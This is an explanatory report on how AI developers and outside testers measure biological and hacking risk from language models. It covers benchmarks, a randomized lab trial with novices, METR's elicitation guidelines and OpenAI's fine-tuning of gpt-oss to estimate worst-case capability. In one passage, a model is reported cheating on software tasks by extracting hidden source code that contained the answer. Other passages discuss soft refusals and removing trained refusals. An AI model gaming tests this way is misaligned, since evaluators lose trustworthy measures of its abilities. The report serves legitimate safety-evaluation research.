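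Ho and Berg found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could not interpret many of the rest. In one Anthropic trial, the threshold for concern was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic didn't explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but publishing a scale's range seems unlikely to help an attacker. They add that companies have a reason to test lightly, because an alarming result brings extra safety work. Four of the eight developers had released no information about whether they tested for biological risk.

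### New tests in the GPT-6.2 system card

Testers have responded by moving away from questions with a fixed answer key. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's own account of the model's tests and safeguards, separates the tests for its High threshold in biology from those for Critical, the level above. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and slightly better overall on the Critical ones. He doubts that it belongs at Critical but isn't confident.

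The card also describes several exploratory tests, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions at length. In one, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made them public, so the model can't have memorised them. Bio-Probe also avoids VCT's problem with disputed answer keys, because the right answers come from experiments instead of a panel's opinion.

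Bio-Probe is limited by its size, with only 21 results to predict. Suppose OpenAI counted right and wrong predictions. A model guessing at random would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so a tester might require 15 before ruling out luck. But a model that is truly right 65% of the time would reach 15 only about 36% of the time, so the test would usually miss its skill. Using probabilities helps because they carry more information than right-or-wrong answers, but results from the same academic may be related, in which case the 21 would provide less information than 21 independent results. Bio-Probe could reveal a very strong ability to predict experimental results, but a mediocre score would be largely inconclusive. It also can't show whether the model could carry out any of the experiments.

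EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent a new computational method for predicting things like enzyme function, protein stability, or which bacteria a virus will infect. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has anticipated. It measures how accurately the method predicts held-back results, and grades the method's novelty separately. The accuracy measure is objective and has no ceiling at human level, since a method can beat everything humans have built, but the novelty grade depends on the grader's judgement.

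OpenAI says this benchmark measures the model's "propensity" to develop approaches that are both novel and accurate. A model that could invent a method but uses a reliable standard one would therefore score low on novelty, and a tester might mistake this for a lack of creativity. High scores would show creativity in computational biology, but they are only a proxy for the ability to think of a new biological threat.

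Sequitur Research's test is the most ambitious of the new ones. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, and written questions test almost none of these skills. It got no further guidance once a run had started.

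But a simulated experiment can't reproduce the unexpected failures of a real one, because it can fail only in ways that its programmers included. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have. As on AISI's Cooling Tower range, a poor overall result wouldn't show which skill was missing. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk from SecureBio, recommends that each evaluation measure one specific capability. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no threshold yet for a worrying result, so even a perfect run would not trigger any particular safeguard.

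OpenAI also gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of the model without safeguards and asked them to draw out ideas about new threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker with no specialist knowledge at an early stage. According to the passage Turner quotes, they concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is some reassurance about that kind of attacker, but much weaker evidence about what an expert could get from the model with detailed prompts, because the exercise excluded such prompts by design. OpenAI kept the details secret for safety reasons, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the two experts were.

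SecureBio has moved in the same direction as OpenAI. In one of its newer tests, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. This kind of test is harder to saturate than a quiz. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, where a score above 100% means that the model's version beat the published one. However, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's written test of molecular biology and on a test of getting past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

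### Two readings of a score above the experts

Some people treat VCT scores as strong evidence that models have knowledge an attacker could use. The questions come from problems virologists met in their own work, a web search doesn't answer them, and the best models get almost three times as many right as specialists do. SecureBio concedes that a beginner would struggle to ask such detailed questions. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models can get a beginner to the point where people get stuck, and that VCT tests the problems virologists expect an unguided person to fail on.

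A sceptic can accept these scores and still argue that they only show how well models answer written questions. The writer of a VCT question has already noticed what matters, described it and supplied the right picture, which a user in a laboratory would have to do themselves. Much laboratory skill is also physical and comes only with practice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policymakers should not rely on tests that lack a sound theoretical basis, and calls for precise threat models and controlled studies under realistic conditions.

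Recent tests on raw laboratory records give the sceptics some support. In *LabBench* (unrelated to LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria follow what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but sensible choice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a similar benchmark with 100 routine tasks. The company worries that benchmarks built on figures chosen for publication miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

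However, Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. A user who can supply the hint may therefore get much more out of the same model. Similarly, Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. So VCT scores are probably a better guide to how much a model could help someone with laboratory experience than a novice.

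Ho and Berg think that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They conclude that the published tests make the danger plausible but don't provide strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with a model's help. A low VCT score from a well-elicited model would have been a good reason to worry less, but models stopped scoring low on the test in 2024.

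Testers can learn what benchmark scores mean in practice only by comparing them with what people achieve in the laboratory. SecureBio suggests recording how participants in laboratory studies use a model and where it fails to help them. If one model helps people avoid a common mistake and another doesn't, the first should also do better on a benchmark question about that mistake. Testers could then use the benchmark as a low-cost estimate of how much each new release would help. But this requires laboratory results for several models of different ability, because a study of a single model can show only whether that model helped, not whether models with higher scores help more.

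## A laboratory trial with 153 novices, and its reanalysis

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies how AI changes what people can do in biology, ran the largest public trial of models' help in a real laboratory. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through a set of tasks. About half could use leading language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. This surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict the result, since models were already outscoring virologists on written tests.

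Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The account of the trial they published in November 2026 is less reassuring, because they attribute many of the failures to bad advice that newer models no longer give.

### How Active Site ran the trial

Earlier uplift studies mostly had people write plans or look up information, and the few that involved hands-on work were very small or short. For its laboratory trial, Active Site recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Of these, 81% were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

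Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and 76 to work without them. Random assignment tends to even out differences in talent and motivation, so if one group does much better, the models are the likely reason.

The internet group could search, read forums and watch videos, but Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in this group later admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The model group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous biology requests, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result.

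The five tasks model how a scientist would make a virus from its known genetic sequence, and three of them form the core sequence of steps. Active Site chose low-risk materials for the tasks. Staff told participants the goal of each task but gave them no instructions or technical help. There were 39 four-hour sessions, and participants could try a task as often as they liked.

The team publicly registered the trial before it began, and registered its analysis plan before anyone doing the analysis knew who was in which group. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together, so the scientists who assessed them could not tell whose work they were judging. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but because of this blinding, nobody who made that decision could have picked a mark to favour one group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association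 of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

### The results

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 0.059 |

The P value here is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is below 0.05. For the cell culture result, P is slightly above that.

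Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider and statistically significant: 79.7% of the model group succeeded, against 62.5% of the control group (P = 0.025). But the team ran this comparison on several tasks, and even four independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 19% of the time. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. This is consistent with a real benefit, although these measures partly capture the same thing as the success rate.

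The groups were closer on the other four tasks. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the model group led by three to six percentage points on three of them and trailed by two points on the fourth.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the model group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches the last step of a task has also passed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can raise the figures for many steps at once. A more careful analysis, based on how far each person got in each task, put the probability that the models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

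### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people in the model group had completed it, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

If the models really doubled a novice's chance of finishing, each of the nine finishers would have had a two in three chance of coming from the model group. Four or fewer of the nine would still come from that group about 14% of the time, so the observed result would be unlikely but not strange. With only nine finishers, at least eight would have had to come from the model group for the difference to be statistically significant. The published 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling.

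The team had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At those rates, 150 participants would have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates the team saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, raising that chance to 80% would take about 310 people in each group, four times as many.

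"No significant difference" therefore means that the data were consistent with both a modest effect and none. Concluding that there was no uplift would require an interval narrow enough to exclude any uplift worth worrying about. Active Site itself claims only some confidence that the effect was not large.

The trial is strong evidence against what most forecasters expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known: 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% without models and 40% with them. In the trial, 4 of the 77 novices with models finished. The usual 95% upper bound on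 the true rate is therefore about 13%, so a rate of 27% is very unlikely for these models, novices and conditions. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that someone with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without one. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the statistical model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. They put the probability that the language models helped at all at about 86%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still,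 it uses much more of the evidence, and a modest benefit summarizes the trial better than no benefit.

These figures are averages, but success was concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, about 14 people completed one of the two harder core tasks and 9 completed the other. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, one or two people would have completed both, but five did. A novice who went on to make a weapon would probably resemble those five more than the typical participant, and the trial is far too small to show how much models help people like that.

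### How novices used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models. 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

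People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence that the models don't help, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. Hong and colleagues think the result suggests that using a model well takes more prompting skill than participants gained from four hours of training.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, explains in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that a trial like this measures both what the model can do and how well people use it at once. A disappointing result may therefore come from how people used the model, and can be a false negative, like a low score from a poor scaffold. Companies might later build tools that make the model easier for beginners to use.

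Novices have done much better on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, including questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, and 47 people with science backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer coding tasks. Models working alone still did better than novices working with models, so the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

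Part of the loss is in the prompts. Unlike the writer of a benchmark question, a novice may not know which details matter and may ask, for instance, "which of these should I use?" without explaining what the result has to do. One model might guess, while another might ask for the missing information. A benchmark of well-written questions would give both the same score, although the second would be far more useful to a beginner. (The example is invented.)

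### What went wrong in one of the core tasks

The reanalysis focused on a core task in which participants had to choose a combination of materials and a suitable method, mostly at a computer, before starting the hands-on work. In the original data, 60 people in the model group requested materials for this task and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. These results made it look as though the models had helped nearly everyone plan well, and most had then failed because they were clumsy or inexperienced in the lab.

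In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found a problem with that count. Many people had requested several options, including the right ones, but their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded each person by what they had used in their final attempt.

| Stage | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
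| Requested any materials for the task | 60 |
| Requested materials that included the right ones | 56 |
| Used a right combination in the final attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 people in the original count.

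Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, because nobody can know whether the other 31 would also have failed at the bench with the right plan. Those who found a workable plan may well have been the more careful participants. With only 29 people, the true rate could be between about 25% and 60%. Coding only the final attempt also misses people who abandoned a better earlier plan.

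The conversations help explain the wrong choices. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often gave incorrect answers for this task, and that the model group requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the right ones at a similar rate. In their reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and handled poorly written prompts much worse. Both differences matter for novices, who write poor prompts and often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

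### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

Many people who doubt that AI could help a beginner make a biological weapon point to tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, because delicate procedures rely on a trained hand and eye. On this view, a model could be trained on every paper ever written and still be unable to teach someone what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Some readers thought Active Site's result confirmed this view, while others replied that the models of 2025 weren't good enough.

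The recoded figures are consistent with both planning and hands-on work being barriers. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, so hands-on work, or something else after the planning stage, stopped more than half of them. Another 31 people had already failed at the planning stage, and better manual skills would not have helped them.

The cell culture result counts against the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument. Biologists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, so the trial's designers expected it to be hard, but 55% of the internet group managed it without a teacher. The models' benefit was also clearest on this task. Perhaps some of what people call tacit knowledge can be learned from videos, or through repeated attempts with a person or a model answering questions.

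Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported in December 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute had reached a more worrying conclusion. The institute found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that models were much more helpful than specialists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Active Site's. Some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks, including some who had no model, so the number who succeed with a model has to be compared with the number who would have succeeded without one.

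The same goes for the reanalysis. The counts in the table cover only the model group, but 14 people in the internet group, or 18%, also completed the task. To find out whether the models' mistakes left users worse off than an ordinary search would have, someone would need to recode the internet group's notebooks in the same way. If the internet group chose unworkable plans just as often, the models' mistakes explain why there was little uplift, but they didn't leave users worse off than a search would have.

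There is a strong case that model error was a major barrier in this task, but only a weak one that it was the sole barrier. The reanalysis is less informative about the other tasks, which had no comparable planning step at a computer.

### What a repeat with current models could settle

The two explanations predict different results if novices try the same task with current models and those models give everyone who requests materials a workable plan. If the 31 people with bad plans had received workable ones and then done as well at the bench as the other 29, about 13 more would have succeeded, bringing the total to 25 of 77, or 32%, twice the actual rate. If hands-on skill was the barrier for those 31, most of them would still have failed and the rate would have stayed close to 16%.

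A repeat of the trial should therefore record how many people had a workable plan as well as how many succeeded. If far more people start lab work with a workable plan and about 41% of them still succeed, bad advice was holding the earlier group back. If a smaller share of them succeed, the earlier 41% partly reflected the talent of those who had found a workable plan by themselves.

The core sequence may change less, because it also requires success at the other tasks. The median forecast collected by Parry and colleagues was that 7% of the model group would finish in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis, so they did not know how many failures began with a bad plan. A trial of the same size would have little chance of confirming a change as small as the one forecast for 2026, because 7% of a group of 77 is about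 five finishers instead of four.

The forecasters were asked to imagine a much larger effect, with 25% of novices finishing with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold effect in the laboratory to only roughly double the risk.

Active Site has been running new studies. In a job advertisement titled *Research Protocol Technician*, it sought people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks from 26 June 2026, either with or without an AI model. A second advertisement with the same title covered 24 September to 20 November. Active Site doesn't appear to have published results from either round.

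If the autumn participants do better than those of 2025, part of the reason could be that they knew more when they started. The summer advertisement kept the limit of two weeks' experience, but the autumn one specified only "limited" experience and was also open to people with advanced degrees in chemistry. Comparing people with and without AI in the same round avoids this problem, if Active Site again assigned them at random.

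### Why a trial describes models that developers have already replaced

When the trial began in June 2025, participants had models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was released six weeks later, and Claude Opus 4.1 was released four days before the trial ended. In all, Righetti counts four leading models released during the trial. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and the reanalysis came nine months after that.

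Much of this delay is hard to avoid. Cells take days to grow, and novices need time to make mistakes and learn from them. Before the first session, the team also had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit 153 people who were free for eight weeks. Four people worked on the project for more than a year. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

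Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such a trial well is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with Righetti's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Once a team has recruited participants, testing another model with them adds little to the cost.

The trial measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about for years. That result will stay useful for longer than the models tested, and so will the notebooks and conversations, which researchers can reuse. MATS's *Active Site*, a description of research projects for fellows on an AI safety training programme, proposes using data from the 2025 and 2026 studies to predict how participants would have done with a different model. Researchers could then check a new model within days of its release. Such predictions are uncertain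 because better early advice changes what a person does and asks next, and the old records don't contain those later questions. *Active Site* also proposes testing the predictions against laboratory results that the researchers have held back.

Some tasks can be tested in a shorter trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot outside biology in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone has a model, this design measures what the newer one adds over the older one. It can't show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search. Eight hours is also far too short for most laboratory work.

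Righetti proposes running full laboratory trials about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each release. If a model proved more helpful in a trial than expected from its benchmark scores, the developer could tighten its safeguards. This wouldn't work once the developer had published the model's weights, because it would no longer control the model.

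## How hard to try before calling a model incapable: METR's guidelines and OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In the quicker tests that developers run on each release, testers must eventually stop improving the prompts and record that the model failed. Two published documents differ on when that is reasonable. METR proposed a general procedure in March 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that anyone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish.

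METR's guidelines are an early proposal. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It designed the procedure with tests of whether a model can work on its own in mind, but the same steps can be used to test other capabilities. The aim is a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without the tester having to make all of those improvements first.

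### METR's procedure

Testers start with basic elicitation. If the model doesn't already follow instructions and use tools reliably, they train it to do so, and they give it the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the model needs room to reason, a command line, and some way to keep track of a long task. If several versions of the model exist, testers should use the one that performs best.

Testers then tune the scaffold and train the model on a set of development tasks, and hold back a separate set of test tasks for the final score. They can stop tuning once they have fixed every trivial failure and dealt with all the major types of failure that remain. They can also stop after dealing with the five most important types, if fixing those only reveals new ones.

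METR sorts failures into three kinds and treats each differently.

| Kind | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to ability, and one fix works for nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and rerun, patch it and carry on, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Count it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development tasks |
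| Tradeoff | Easy to fix here, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and then count what remains as failures |

Deciding whether a failure is spurious or real partly means predicting whether someone else could easily fix it. METR suggests that an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot a spurious mistake, and that the mistake should recur in the same direction. For example, training could probably correct a model that always underestimates a task's difficulty, but a model that errs in both directions may simply be bad at judging difficulty.

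Later in 2024, METR tried the scheme on GPT-4o. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. METR also took ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, went back to that point in each run, and resampled the next action until the model didn't make the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

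Three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action. METR's guidelines list repetitive behaviour as spurious, so a second repair might have helped some of those succeed too. The experiment shows that some failures called spurious can be repaired, but it can't show how many of the 78 can, because METR chose a mistake that looked easy to fix and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

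### The same runs, four scores

Suppose a tester gives a model 40 tasks and it solves 10. The tester reads the 30 failures and classes 12 as spurious, 15 as real and 3 as tradeoffs. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Treatment | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 25% |
| Repair the 12 spurious failures and rerun; 5 succeed | 15 | 37.5% |
| Count all 12 spurious failures as successes | 22 | 55% |
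| Count the 3 tradeoffs as successes too | 25 | 62.5% |

The guidelines rule out only the first row. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 50%, the tester's choice among the other three rows would determine whether those safeguards were required.

The 37.5% figure is also correct only if the seven repeat failures were real. A repair often lets the model get far enough to hit the next bug, and METR wants testers to fix every spurious failure that appears. Counting all 12 as successes could overstate the model's ability, since a model that didn't refuse might still have got the answer wrong.

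A tester with little time could first compare the two extreme scores with the threshold. If even the 62.5% were comfortably below it, or the uncorrected 25% were already above it, the question would be settled without any repairs. The laborious reruns are worth doing when the threshold lies between the two scores.

The adjusted score still depends on how the tester sorts the failures. If the tester had wrongly classed half of the 12 spurious failures as real, counting the rest as successes would give 40% instead of 55%.

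### Checking the testers

A developer that wants a low score can get one by wrongly classing failures as real. METR therefore suggests that a third party read the transcripts of the test runs. Each run counted as a failure should come with a summary of what went wrong, and the reviewer should check that the failure was real or a tradeoff. The reviewer should also check that the testers had not seen the problem on the development tasks, had tried and failed to fix it, or had left it until after the five biggest problems. Choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score.

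The guidelines also list red flags in the scores. Success should fall steadily as tasks get harder, so a low score on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a success on a very hard task may be a lucky guess. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts at the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the scaffold may sometimes crash. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the testers tuned the scaffold too closely to the development tasks.

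METR also recommends that testers run the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, whose abilities are well known. If that model scores much lower than expected, the procedure is probably at fault. Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it. Project Naptime was in effect such an attempt, and it showed that Meta's published buffer overflow scores had been far too low. However, the second team may succeed only after the developer has released the model.

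METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, though that may still be too slow before a release. METR also warned that the measured capability could be too low, because some limitations never show up as a distinct mistake that a tester could fix.

Since then, false successes have become as troublesome as false failures. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the runs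 with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. When a model cheats on a task, the transcript often doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. In 2024 METR had worried that testers might lower a score by dismissing too many successes as spurious. It proposed changing and rerunning a task only if there was a clear bug or if people now found the task much easier than before.

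### Reading thousands of transcripts

Both the sorting and the review require someone to read what the model did. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2025 that it had analysed 6,390 test transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and found problems including refusals and faulty tools. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about 40 working weeks to read them all.

AISI and Meridian Labs built an open-source tool, Inspect Scout, for searching transcripts. It can look for phrases that models use when they refuse, or use another language model to judge each transcript. A phrase search would miss what Meta calls a soft refusal. When Meta ran gpt-oss on Cybench, the model sometimes described a strategy for solving a challenge without taking any of the steps. It solved none of the hard challenges, and Meta thinks these soft refusals may have contributed.

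*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a more recent guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written by government institutes for outside testers. It mostly covers question-and-answer tests that software can grade, but keeps much of METR's approach. It recommends that testers read failed runs and sort the failures systematically. If they automate the reading, they should compare the automated judgements with human ones on a sample.

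The Network recommends three separate sets of tasks instead of two. Testers look closely at two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% of the total, and keep 20–30% for the final score. The Network calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. With 40 tasks, the final set would contain only 8 to 12, too few for a precise score. The Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more.

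### How much more effort could add

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, introduces a checklist for the institute's own researchers. They should establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot, fix glaring failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They should also report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The institute adapts elicitation to the attacker it has in mind, since a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in their ability to write prompts, judge answers and pay for computing power.

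The institute says research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. The figure probably comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, asking it to reason step by step, and choosing the best of many answers. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more computing power an unaided model would need in training to match the score of a model using the technique. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5 and some were above 20, while any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

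A gain of 10 doesn't make a model ten times as capable. The gain often applies only to tasks that suit the technique, as a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, and have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the techniques are now part of how developers build models, so a tester in 2026 can't expect the same gain from asking a model to think step by step. The proposal for a safety buffer remains useful. Under it, a developer acts when a model's measured ability is still below the level it fears, to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet.

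An experiment by METR suggests a smaller buffer for a model that its developer has already trained well. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks that it had not used for tuning. The model solved 5% of them before OpenAI taught it to follow instructions, and 30% after OpenAI's further training. METR's better prompts, tools and selection of actions raised this to 38%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

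Better scaffolds had far larger effects on InterCode-CTF and in Project Naptime, but there they replaced poor ones. METR's simple scaffold was reasonable from the start, beating two popular open-source agents running on the same model. The remaining gain therefore depends heavily on how much work has already gone into elicitation, and a single multiplier would be too large for some tests and too small for others.

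### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

METR's procedure estimates what others could do by repairing failures. OpenAI tested gpt-oss more directly, by trying to do what an attacker might do. OpenAI had found that the ordinary version was below its High threshold in every category it tracks. But it was going to publish the weights, so it also had to consider what the model could do after someone else trained it further.

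In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested them. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure, and millions of dollars to spend on computing power, who could improve gpt-oss substantially but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

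They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats. They reasoned that if gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after this training, it was also below High.

| Test | Result after further training |
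|---|---|
| Four internal biology tests | Below o3 on three, one point above it on the fourth |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | No model completed any without hints |

On biology, gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests another open model was already at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already freely available. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it.

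The biology tests also show why testers want a helpful-only model. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 for the biology comparison. For hacking they used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time on those tests. METR also had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without trained refusals.

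Training added little to the hacking scores. The ordinary model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, using tools badly and giving up too soon.

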